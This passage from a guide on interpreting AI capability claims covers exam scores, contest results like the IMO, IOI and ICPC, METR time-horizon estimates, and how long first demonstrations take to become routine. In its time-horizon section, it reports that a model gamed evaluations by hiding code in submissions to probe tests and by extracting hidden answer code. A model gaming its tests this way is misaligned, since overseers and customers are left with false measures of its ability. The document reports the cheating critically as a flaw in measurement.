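- If the announcement gives a percentile, find out who the other test-takers were. For a forecast about professional work, compare the model with people who passed.
- Find out who graded the answers, and whether they knew which were the model's. Be especially careful with essays.
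- Check whether the answer key affected which answers counted. If it did, ignore the score and look for one from a single attempt at each question.
- Compare the date of the exam with the date of the training data. If the exam is older and nobody has tried reworded questions, the score is weak evidence about new problems.
- Look for the model's results on other exams, including those that the developer didn't advertise.
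- List what the job requires that the exam leaves out, such as getting the facts from a confused client, and look for a test of those things. If there isn't one, raise the forecast for work that resembles the exam, and keep the forecast for the whole job close to its base rate.

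## Reading programming and mathematics contest results

Contests avoid several faults of exams. The organisers write new problems and keep them secret until the start, so a model can't have memorised the answers. Everyone knows the date in advance, and outside judges usually mark the work. But most contests limit only what a competitor submits, so a company can have its system write thousands of solutions and submit a chosen few. A contest score may therefore still be the best of many attempts.

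An early test of GPT-4 showed why the problems have to be new. Codeforces runs programming contests online and rates the difficulty of every problem. In March 2023 the engineer Horace He reported that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten of the site's easiest problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. If the ten successes had fallen at random among the twenty problems, the chance of all ten being old ones would be about 1 in 185,000. GPT-4 had almost certainly seen solutions to the old problems in training, so testing it only on those would have badly overestimated its ability to write new programs.

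A live contest gives this protection only until it ends, because people post solutions soon afterwards. A company that runs the test later needs a model with training data from before the contest and no internet access. Even in a live contest, a model can rely on standard methods from old problems, so a good result may not carry over to work with few past examples.

### From a million programs to ten submissions

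In a programming contest, an automatic judge runs each submitted program on hidden tests. AlphaCode, a DeepMind system from 2022, wrote up to a million programs for each problem and submitted at most ten. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, describe how it chose them:

1. It wrote half the programs in Python and half in C++, with random hints about topic and difficulty in the prompts to make the programs differ.
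2. It ran each program on the few example tests printed with the problem, and threw out the failures, which were about 99% of the total.
3. It ran the survivors on extra inputs made up by another model, and grouped the programs that gave identical outputs.
4. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group.

Grouping helps even though nobody knows the right outputs for the extra inputs. Faulty programs tend to go wrong in different ways, while correct ones produce the same outputs and so form a large group.

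In simulations of ten Codeforces contests, AlphaCode finished in the top 54.3% on average, close to the middle of the field. On a separate set of problems, with at most ten submissions allowed for each, it solved 21.0% when it wrote a thousand programs per problem and 34.2% when it wrote a million.

OpenAI used a similar method at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. Its system, o1-ioi, was a version of the o1 model with extra training for contests. The IOI sets six problems worth 100 points each, gives partial credit for easier subtasks, and allows 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI's paper, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), gives the number of programs generated as 10,000 per problem in one passage and 10,000 per subtask in another. It also reports the scores o1-ioi would have got under other rules,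 and the score of a later model, o3, on the same problems.

| System | Submissions per problem | How the system chose them | Score out of 600 | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | At random | 156 on average | Not given |
| o1-ioi | 50 | Grouping and ranking | 213 | 49th percentile |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | No selection | 362.14 | Just above the gold threshold of about 360 |
| o3 | 50 | The 50 of 1,024 that took the most computing | 395.64 | Gold |

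o1-ioi was an average contestant under the real rules and a gold medallist when it could submit everything. Careful selection added 57 points to the random choice. Another 149 points were out of reach because the system had written better programs but couldn't tell which they were. A programmer with a thorough set of tests could have found them, so 362 is the better guide to what o1-ioi could do for that programmer. Someone with no such tests should have expected 213 at most.

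The score with 10,000 submissions turned out to be a good early sign. A few months later, o3 beat it with 50 submissions and a very simple selection rule, which suggests that further training had turned occasional successes into common ones. o3 had also learned to check its work on some problems by writing a slow but simple program and comparing that program's answers with those of its fast one. The o3 result is slightly weaker evidence than a live entry because OpenAI ran the test after the contest, although the model's training data ended before the contest and OpenAI searched that data for the problems.

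All these methods depend on being able to run the programs. The example tests remove most of the bad ones, and the system can stop once the judge accepts a submission. A manager choosing among 10,000 draft business plans doesn't have example tests or a judge to check them.

### The programming results of 2025 and 2026

The World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) give teams of three university students five hours to solve 12 problems. In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12. CPHOF, a website of contest records, lists St. Petersburg State University as the human winner with 11. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, Google's system solved 10, including one that no human team solved.

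OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that its system's first submission was correct on 11 problems and its ninth was correct on the hardest. GPT-5 and an experimental model wrote the solutions, and the experimental model decided which to submit. The models could run their code but had no internet access. The statement doesn't give how many solutions the models wrote or how much computing they used.

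Even if the system generated thousands of drafts, it picked a correct one 11 times without any feedback from the judge. A year earlier, o1-ioi was much worse at this. The missing figures therefore matter less for judging the system's ability than for estimating its cost. Other systems have needed far more feedback from the judge. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes an NVIDIA model that solved 10 of the 12 problems, but only 8 of them within 100 submissions.

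NVIDIA gave much more detail about its run at the 2026 IOI. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 535.4 out of 600, compared with 498.27 for the best human and a gold threshold of 361.12. For each problem, the system wrote 200 programs in each of four rounds and 1,000 in a fifth. It submitted ten per round and used the judge's scores to guide the next round. NVIDIA used up to 760 GPUs, the chips that run AI models.

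The extra attempts made a large difference. On the previous year's problems, a general version of the system scored 304 from single attempts and 502 after five rounds. For the live contest, the engineers accepted a weaker model so that it could make more attempts. They stored its numbers less precisely, which lowered its single-attempt score from 59.4% to 52.8% of the marks but let it write 3.7 times as fast.

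Luck also affected the score. Five later runs of the general version on the 2026 problems scored between 495.0 and 545.8. Their average, 521.7, would have beaten the best human, but the lowest score would have lost by about three points. NVIDIA says that the live run was unofficial and that nobody from the IOI supervised it.

### The mathematical olympiads

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), students write proofs for six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each, and human graders give each proof up to seven points. There is no automatic judge and no second submission, so an AI system that generates several proofs has to select the best one itself.

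In 2024 Google's systems scored 28 out of 42, enough for a silver medal, but experts had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the computing took two to three days. A year later its Gemini model scored 35, enough for gold, working in ordinary English and within the time limit. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, explain that the model explored several solutions in parallel and had a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general tips. They don't say how many solutions it explored or how much computing it used.

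OpenAI also solved five of the six problems in 2025. Its announcement, quoted by Willison, said that the model had no tools or internet access and that three former medallists had graded the proofs. The IMO graded Google's proofs, but its president said in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* that the organisation couldn't validate either company's methods, how much computing they used or whether humans had helped. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* adds that there were no formal rules for AI entries, and that company representatives carried laptops around the closing party asking graders to mark proofs on the spot.

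A medal also depends on the year's problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The IMO usually has two hard problems, but in 2025 it had five easy or medium ones and one that Chen rated "brutal". Both companies' models solved the five and failed the sixth. Epoch AI concludes that the models had become more reliable on problems of a familiar difficulty, and that the result was not evidence of a new ability. Forecasters learn more from which problems a system solved than from which medal it won.

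In July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (also called RedNote), announced the first perfect AI scores at the IMO, 42 out of 42, which only 7 of the 666 human contestants matched. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that companies received the problems after the students had finished, and had to submit their proofs within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said the rules banned human intervention and that the IMO's organisers did the grading. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, notes that Xiaohongshu used the lightest of its three new models. The score is therefore less likely to have required enormous computing power, though a light model can still write many drafts.

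NVIDIA's IMO entry that year scored only 30, one point above the gold threshold, but it is the best documented. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that three versions of NVIDIA's model wrote 384 proofs of each problem in the first round and up to 192 in each later round. Two of the versions then each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if it was rated perfect all 16 times.

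The rule had to be strict because the judges were unreliable. In a check on 300 practice proofs, the rule accepted about 1% of the wrong ones but rejected 81% of the right ones. Requiring only 14 perfect judgments would have accepted 17% of the wrong ones. At the IMO, the four proofs that passed all earned full marks. No proof of the other two problems passed, so the system submitted its best attempts, which earned one point each.

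The judges had expected a total of about 32. A separate jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made the same mistake, so adding more AI judges might not have corrected it. More attempts by one version of the model didn't help much either, since attempts by the same model tend to fail for the same reasons. On 30 practice problems, doubling its attempts from 128 to 256 raised the total mark from 135 to 139 out of 210. Spending about the same on 64 attempts by a differently trained version raised it to 159.

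The table lists what the teams' accounts and the news reports gave for each result.

| Result | Solutions written | Submissions | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ICPC 2025: 12 of 12 | Not given | 1 on eleven problems, 9 on the last | Not given |
| Google, IMO 2025: 35 of 42 | Not given | 1 per problem | Not given |
| OpenAI, IMO 2025: 5 of 6 problems | Not given | 1 per problem | Not given |
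| Huawei and Xiaohongshu, IMO 2026: 42 of 42 | Not given | 1 per problem | Not given |
| NVIDIA, IMO 2026: 30 of 42 | 384 per problem in round one, up to 192 in each later round | 1 per problem | About 4,800 GPU-hours |
| NVIDIA, IOI 2026: 535.4 of 600 | Up to 1,800 per problem | Up to 50 per problem | Up to 760 GPUs |

When the number of drafts per problem isn't reported, a forecaster could reasonably assume it was in the hundreds, as in NVIDIA's entries, and expect worse results from a single answer.

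### Which results reach the public

A company that does badly in a contest can usually keep quiet about it. Suppose a system has a 30% chance of gold in any one contest, and its developer enters it in five and announces only successes. The developer then has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of having at least one gold to announce. Forecasters can check for this by looking at the same system's results in other contests. OpenAI did well on this check in 2025, since The Decoder reports that the models behind its ICPC result had also reached gold level at the IMO and the IOI. A system with a 30% chance in each contest would win gold in all three less than 3% of the time.

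Unofficial runs leave more room for selection. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, by the coding-agent company Cline, reports that the cheap model DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 on the 2026 problems. Cline ran each model several times and kept the best score on each problem, but gave only the price of the best run. The model solved three problems completely, for 21 points, and got the other 9 from its best partial answers. AI graders awarded all 30 points, and the model would have missed gold with two fewer. NVIDIA's AI judges were too generous by about that much. The run shows that cheap models can now solve some olympiad problems, but a user would not get gold for 12 cents from one attempt.

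The scaffold can matter as much as the model. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) tested several models on the same 2026 problems, first in their makers' own coding agents and then in a scaffold called AutoFyn. GLM 5.2's score rose from 20.7 to 32.0, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rose by only 2 points. Testers also report different scores for the same model. The investor Deedy Das reported a perfect score for Kimi K3, but Cline's best score for it was 35. With gaps this large, an unofficial score a few points above a medal threshold is weak evidence that the model would earn the medal.

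### What contest success predicted

OpenAI tested four of its models on recent Codeforces contests and on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, and scores on the two rose together.

| Model | Codeforces rating | Percentile of contestants | Gain on SWE-bench Verified over the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th | |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd | 8.1 points |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th | 8.6 points |
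| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th | 22.8 points |

Across four models from one company, each 100 points of contest rating went with a gain of roughly two percentage points on repairs. The sample is small, and the same training probably improved both abilities. Still, someone who dismissed the contest results would have missed real progress in everyday programming.

The contest percentile was a poor guide to the models' skill at such work. o3 outranked 99.8% of Codeforces contestants, yet it failed 28% of the repairs even though OpenAI allowed it five tries at each. On 65 small projects from the recruitment company HackerRank, o1 passed 76% of the tests on average but completed only 64% of the projects. A contest problem states exactly what the program must do, and its author knows that a short solution exists. In a real project, a programmer often has to find out what the customer wants and fit the new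 code into thousands of existing files.

Projects far longer than any contest problem soon followed, though. Cursor's agents built their web browser four months after the ICPC, and Anthropic's agents wrote their C compiler soon after that. People still argued about whether the browser and compiler worked, whereas passing the ICPC's tests settles that question for a contest program.

In mathematics, the gap between AI performance in contests and in research lasted about a year. After the 2025 IMO, the mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted by Willison, pointed out that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He thought models might struggle to plan and stay consistent over long periods, but said they could overcome these obstacles soon. Marcus, in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, argued that many olympiad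 stars become competent but unremarkable mathematicians because research depends mostly on other skills.

Their caution still looked right in June 2026, when Husain reported in *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* that leading models had fallen short of top mathematicians on research-level problems. A month later Claude Fable 5 found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and in October OpenAI published full solutions to about 6% of the roughly 4,000 problems it had tried. The olympiad medals were therefore a useful early sign of research ability, but a forecaster who assumed models would also solve five-sixths of research problems would have been far too optimistic.

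OpenAI's Alexander Wei, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, described progress in terms of how long top humans need to solve a problem. Models had advanced from school exercises that take about six seconds to olympiad problems that take about 100 minutes. But the time humans need can't fully explain which tasks are hard for models. A refund takes a clerk much less time than an olympiad proof takes a student. Kimi K3 scored at least 35 on the 2026 olympiad in both unofficial tests, yet it succeeded in only 57% of its attempts at the refunds, bookings and other business tasks that Li, Ko and colleagues set.

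## Reading time-horizon measurements

The questions in an exam or contest are usually of similar length, so the result doesn't show how fast a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR, which built RE-Bench, measures this directly. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) focuses on length because agents often seemed to have more trouble with long sequences of actions than with the individual steps.

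A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the model should succeed on about half of its attempts at tasks that take a person two hours. It doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for two hours. The human time only measures the task's difficulty, and agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete.

### From timed tasks to a curve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

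1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program can score each one automatically.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If METR has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.
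3. It chooses a scaffold for the new model on a small practice set, then moves to a separate and larger set of tasks.
4. The agent attempts each task six times, within a limit on tokens and time.
5. Programs and people look for runs in which the agent cheated, and reviewers rescore those runs.
6. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task, and finds the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

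Unlike most demonstrations, this procedure counts failures and keeps METR from improving a score by rewriting the prompt each time the agent fails a test task, because METR does its tuning on other tasks.

The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula for the curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human, in minutes. The left side, called the log-odds, is 0 when p is 50%, about 1.39 when p is 80%, and negative when p is below 50%. METR fits α and β to each model's results. A higher α means a more capable model, and β is how much the log-odds drop each time the task doubles in length. Setting the left side to 0 gives a 50% horizon of 2 to the power α/β minutes.

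### How a two-hour horizon can produce a week-long demo

METR first estimated that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 137 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80% success, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). From 25 to 137 minutes, task length doubles about 2.45 times and the log-odds of success fall by 1.39, so β, the fall in log-odds per doubling, is about 0.57.

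An eight-hour task is 1.81 doublings longer than 137 minutes, so its log-odds of success are about −1.03, which is a 26% chance. The same calculation works for any length. The last column of the table assumes 20 independent tries.

| Human time | Predicted success on one try | At least one success in 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% | almost 100% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | almost 100% |
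| 8 hours | 26% | 99.8% |
| 40 hours | 9% | 84% |

If a company had given GPT-5 twenty projects that each take a person a working week, the model would probably have completed at least one, and the company could have filmed it. The film would have been genuine and still consistent with a time horizon of just over two hours.

The 9% is an extrapolation, because the longest tasks METR used took people about 30 hours. METR's estimate for GPT-5 was also uncertain, with an interval from 68 to 281 minutes. If β stays the same, at least one success in 20 is more likely than not across that interval, with a chance of 66% at the bottom and 96% at the top. When METR later enlarged its set of tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose to 214 minutes, which would make the chance about 93%.

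It depends much more on the tries being independent. Among tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. If runs were independent and succeeded at the rate that a curve like METR's predicts from the task's length, a model's runs on a task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time. They did so 83% of the time.

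So the 84% applies to one try at each of 20 different tasks, not to 20 tries at a single task. Suppose that GPT-5 would always succeed on 4% of week-long tasks, would succeed half the time on another 10%, and would never succeed on the rest. Its average success rate is still 9%. If the company picks one task at random and tries it 20 times, the chance of any success is only 14%. A developer who wants GPT-5 to succeed at a week-long task is therefore more likely to get a success by trying many projects than by repeating one.

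Given the split into thirds, if GPT-5 succeeds on a randomly chosen two-hour task, it has at least an 83% chance of succeeding on a second run of that task, but still about a 50% chance on a different randomly chosen two-hour task.

Suppose a forecaster can't tell whether a new model has GPT-5's horizon or one of 40 hours. If the developers announce one week-long task in advance, the model has a 50% chance of success under the longer horizon and a 9% chance under the shorter one. The likelihood ratio is nearly 6, so a success is good evidence for the longer horizon. If the developers instead try 20 such tasks and show the best result, the chance of at least one success is almost 100% under the longer horizon and 84% under the shorter one, and the ratio drops to 1.2.

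Developers can also choose the kind of project. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) argues that agents already had horizons of more than a hundred hours on extremely well-specified software tasks, such as writing a C compiler, when METR estimated the best model's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, also points out that long projects are easier to divide than short ones. Several people can share a month-long project by writing a plan and each taking a part, but they can't usefully share the fixing of one small bug. Agents can divide work in the same way, so a team of them may complete a project that would take one person a year without any agent doing a task nearly that long.

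METR tries to exclude work that splits easily. It would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A forecaster can likewise judge a long demonstration by the longest part that one agent had to carry through without a clean break. If the project was a compiler with thorough automatic tests, that part may be a few hours long.

### Where the measurements stand

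METR originally found that the best model's 50% horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Progress has since been faster, but the speed depends on the starting date and the tasks. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on METR's older set of tasks and 131 days on the enlarged set. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days on the enlarged set. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.6 if it doubles every 196 days (the original trend) and by a factor of 17 if it doubles every 89 days.

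On November 20, 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, cover the abilities that matter for AI research and warn in their title that those abilities are getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that their time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

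The two figures fit the earlier measurements. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months from GPT-5's 214 minutes in August 2025, it reaches 40 hours about a year later. Someone who correctly dismissed a GPT-5 success on a week-long task as luck could have badly misjudged what models would be able to do by the following autumn.

METR needed longer tasks because models had solved nearly all the old ones. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of them. Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks in this range at least some of the time, but only 4 reliably. The model's estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

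A month later, cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon even harder to estimate. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in this OpenAI model than in any public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal information about the tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR concluded that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated runs with cheating.

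新智元's *OpenAI曝作弊门！GPT-5.6创史上最高作弊率* (2026) reports that the estimate moved between 11.3 and 270 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 11,400 hours. Presumably the higher figure counts at least some of the cheating as success. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours equals about 16 months of progress.

Counting a run that exploits the tests as a success credits the model with work it hasn't shown it can do, but counting it as a failure may understate the ability of a model that could have succeeded without cheating. A forecaster who wants to know what customers will get should use the lower figure, which counts these runs as failures, because customers have no use for code that passes tests only by exploiting them. METR adds that the prompts in its scaffold may affect how often a model cheats, so the rate may differ in a customer's own setup.

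### Uncertain human times and the shape of the curve

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating each task's difficulty from which models solved it, then comparing that difficulty with the human time. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. An increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore reflects much less improvement than an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold on METR's chart. Their curves also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did.

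Most of that gain came from GPT-4-era models, which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn that nobody yet knows whether difficulty will keep rising steadily with length for longer tasks. If 100-hour tasks are barely harder than 40-hour ones, a small improvement in a model could sharply raise its horizon.

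The flat stretch also affects the GPT-5 example, because the 80% horizon of 25 minutes lies inside it. If tasks of 10 and 25 minutes are about equally hard, it is difficult to tell exactly where the curve crosses 80%. An 80% horizon of 12 minutes would lower β to about 0.4 and raise the chance of success on a 40-hour task from 9% to 16%. This flatter curve would also mean more failures on short tasks.

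This may matter more for newer models. Readers discussing *METR time horizons now 10x year* noticed the 50% and 80% horizons diverging after years of moving together, but METR describes the two trends as very similar.

The human times are uncertain too. METR typically had about four human attempts per task, and it relied on an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons were more sensitive. Allowing for people who tried a task and failed raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

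Even the factor of 2.3 has a limited effect on a forecast of when models will reach a certain task length. It is about 1.2 doublings, so at the current pace the date would be wrong by a little over four months. The same factor matters more when deciding whether to give an agent a particular four-hour job today, because it could determine whether the agent is likely to succeed.

ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. If it did, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the others, and the true horizon would have grown faster than the chart shows.

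### Tidy tasks and real work

The bigger objection is that METR's tasks are much tidier than most jobs. Each comes with complete instructions and a program to score the answer. METR acknowledges this, and found in its own research that agents did worse on messier tasks. Performance also dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on the automatic score. A program can check that new code gives the right output, but colleagues also need to understand the code and build on it.

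METR's human times are also longer than an experienced employee would need, because the people it pays are new to each project. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. If a contractor needs eight hours for a repair that the program's usual maintainer could do in two, an agent with an eight-hour horizon has an even chance of completing it.

The fast growth also doesn't necessarily extend to other kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizon lengths. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, concludes that a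 horizon summarises performance on one benchmark and isn't a fixed property of the model.

METR's November update included work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The same report adds that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at this, whereas models were clearly below it a year earlier. So models are improving even on tasks that require judgment, although METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

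### What companies see in their own work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published two days before METR's update, measures how much coding agents help the company's own researchers. The company's agents finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). An earlier OpenAI post with the same main title, published in September, announced an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two reports are compatible, because an agent can complete some tasks that take a person days and still fail at about half of those that take two to four hours.

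The 46% is far below what METR's measurements would suggest. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and the same β as GPT-5 should succeed on about 89% of three-hour tasks. A gap this large probably reflects a difference between the two kinds of work, although OpenAI's agents may not all have used its best model, and the newer models may have a different β.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam (2026) compares horizons at 80% success and finds an even larger gap. For matching models, METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal measurement and 41 times as long as Google's, which Naam takes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam puts the best model from any company at 26.7 hours on September 1, 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

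Naam didn't have METR measurements for these models, so the estimates come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Any error in converting the index into hours would carry over to the ratios. Naam acknowledges the objection that the index may not be the ideal measure. Another objection is that some of the tasks were impossible, since researchers sometimes ask for things that can't be done, whereas METR's tasks have solutions.

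Impossible tasks can greatly shorten an agent's 80% horizon even though the agent is no less capable. Suppose that 15% of the tasks at every length are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones, which it can do only at much shorter lengths. With GPT-5's original figures, the 80% horizon would fall from 25 minutes to under 5. If 19% were impossible, the horizon would be about 40 times shorter, which is as large as the gap that Naam found.

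But impossible tasks alone can't explain the 46%. Even if a fifth of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks were impossible, an agent that succeeded on 89% of the rest would finish about 71% overall. Most of the remaining shortfall probably comes from messier tasks, stricter judges, and human times based on researchers who already know the project. A forecaster should accept Naam's main conclusion, that METR's horizons greatly overstate what agents can reliably do in everyday research, without relying on the factor of 33.

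Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If that continued for a year or two, it would be strong evidence that progress on benchmarks was not carrying over to real work. But four months is a short time, and researchers may give agents vaguer or more awkward work as they come to trust them. OpenAI said in September that its agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks and succeeding at them more often.

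METR's time horizons are the best guide for forecasting self-contained software work with automatic tests, and the trend matters more than any one model's figure. For forecasting work inside a company, success rates on tasks that its employees actually delegated to AI are more relevant, provided the company also reports how it chose the tasks and who judged the results.

### Exam scores, contest results and time horizons compared

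| | Exam scores | Contest results | Time horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts disclosed | Sometimes. Developers may leave out the prompts that did worse. | Usually the submissions, but rarely the number of drafts. | Yes. METR makes six runs per task and counts the failures. |
| Choice of tasks | Examiners choose questions to test people, who usually have the job's other skills as well. | Organisers write new problems, but companies can choose which results to announce. | METR chooses mostly software tasks with complete instructions and automatic scoring. |
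| Checking | Reliable for multiple choice. Essay marks depend on the grader and the marking guide. | Strong in official entries, with hidden tests or independent graders. Weaker in unofficial runs. | Automatic, with human review of suspected cheating. Misses some faults that a colleague would notice. |
| Contamination risk | High for old exams, lower for new ones. | Low during a live contest, higher once solutions are online. | Lower for tasks that METR keeps private, but agents may find the answers by cheating. |
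| What it predicts | Success on similar questions, but not on the rest of the job. | Success on precisely stated problems, and some later progress in programming and research. | Success on self-contained software tasks, and the pace of progress on them. Overstates success on messy work. |
| How much one new result should count | Little if earlier models already passed. More if the model gets a much higher raw score on a new exam in one attempt. | A lot for similar problems if the entry was official. Little if an unofficial score is just above a medal threshold. | A moderate amount. One estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two, so combine it with the trend across several models. |

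## Estimating how long a first success takes to become routine

A manager who has watched an agent finish a week-long project will want to know when agents will be dependable. METR's trend gives a rough date for self-contained software tasks. For other work, a forecaster can start from how long earlier first successes took to become routine, then adjust for how the new case differs.

### Building a base rate for the delay

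The forecaster should choose the past cases before looking up how they turned out. Someone who starts from successful products and traces them back to their first demonstrations will miss the demonstrations that didn't lead to one. In 2011 IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and IBM went on to market it as an adviser to cancer doctors. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million on a Watson project before shelving it, and IBM sold much of its health business in 2022. A forecaster who worked backward from the AI tools that hospitals now depend on would leave Watson out, even though it was an impressive demonstration in 2011.

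Both ends of the delay need a definition. The first success might be the first complete run without human help, and routine use might begin when paying customers can use the system unsupervised. Changing either definition can change the estimated delay by a decade or more, as it does for self-driving cars.

Recent cases need care because some will become routine later. Suppose a forecaster finds ten demonstrations. Four became routine, after 1, 2, 4 and 8 years. Of the other six, two were still not routine after three years, one after six years and three after ten years. The four that became routine took 3.75 years on average, but that average leaves out the other six, which the table includes.

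| Years since the demonstration | Cases at least this old and not yet routine | Became routine that year | Share still not routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 67% |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 50% |

Each row multiplies the previous share by the fraction of cases that had still not become routine, so the third row is 80% × 5/6, or 67%. This method, called the Kaplan–Meier estimate, gives a demonstration an even chance of becoming routine within eight years. A three-year-old case counts for its three years and then leaves the calculation. An abandoned project should stay in the calculation, because it won't become routine in the following year.

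### Self-driving cars

In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could drive itself fastest across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles started and none finished. The best one got a little over seven miles. DARPA doubled the prize for a second race in October 2005, and five of the 23 vehicles finished the 132-mile course. Stanford University's car won in just under seven hours.

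The conditions were much easier than those on a city street. DARPA gave each team a list of points along the route two hours before the start, and the cars met no pedestrians or ordinary traffic.

Google started its self-driving car project in 2009. In October 2015 it let Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, ride alone through Austin, Texas, in a prototype with no steering wheel or pedals. Google called this the first fully driverless ride on public roads. A viewer could easily have concluded that the main problem was solved.

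Many people in the industry expected rapid progress. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people could experience self-driving cars within five years. In 2016 Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer predicted that autonomous vehicles would provide most of his company's rides within five years, and Elon Musk expected a Tesla to drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. Zimmer's and Musk's predictions failed. Brin's is harder to score, because Google's project, by then called Waymo, began offering rides to selected families in Phoenix in April 2017, but with an employee behind the wheel.

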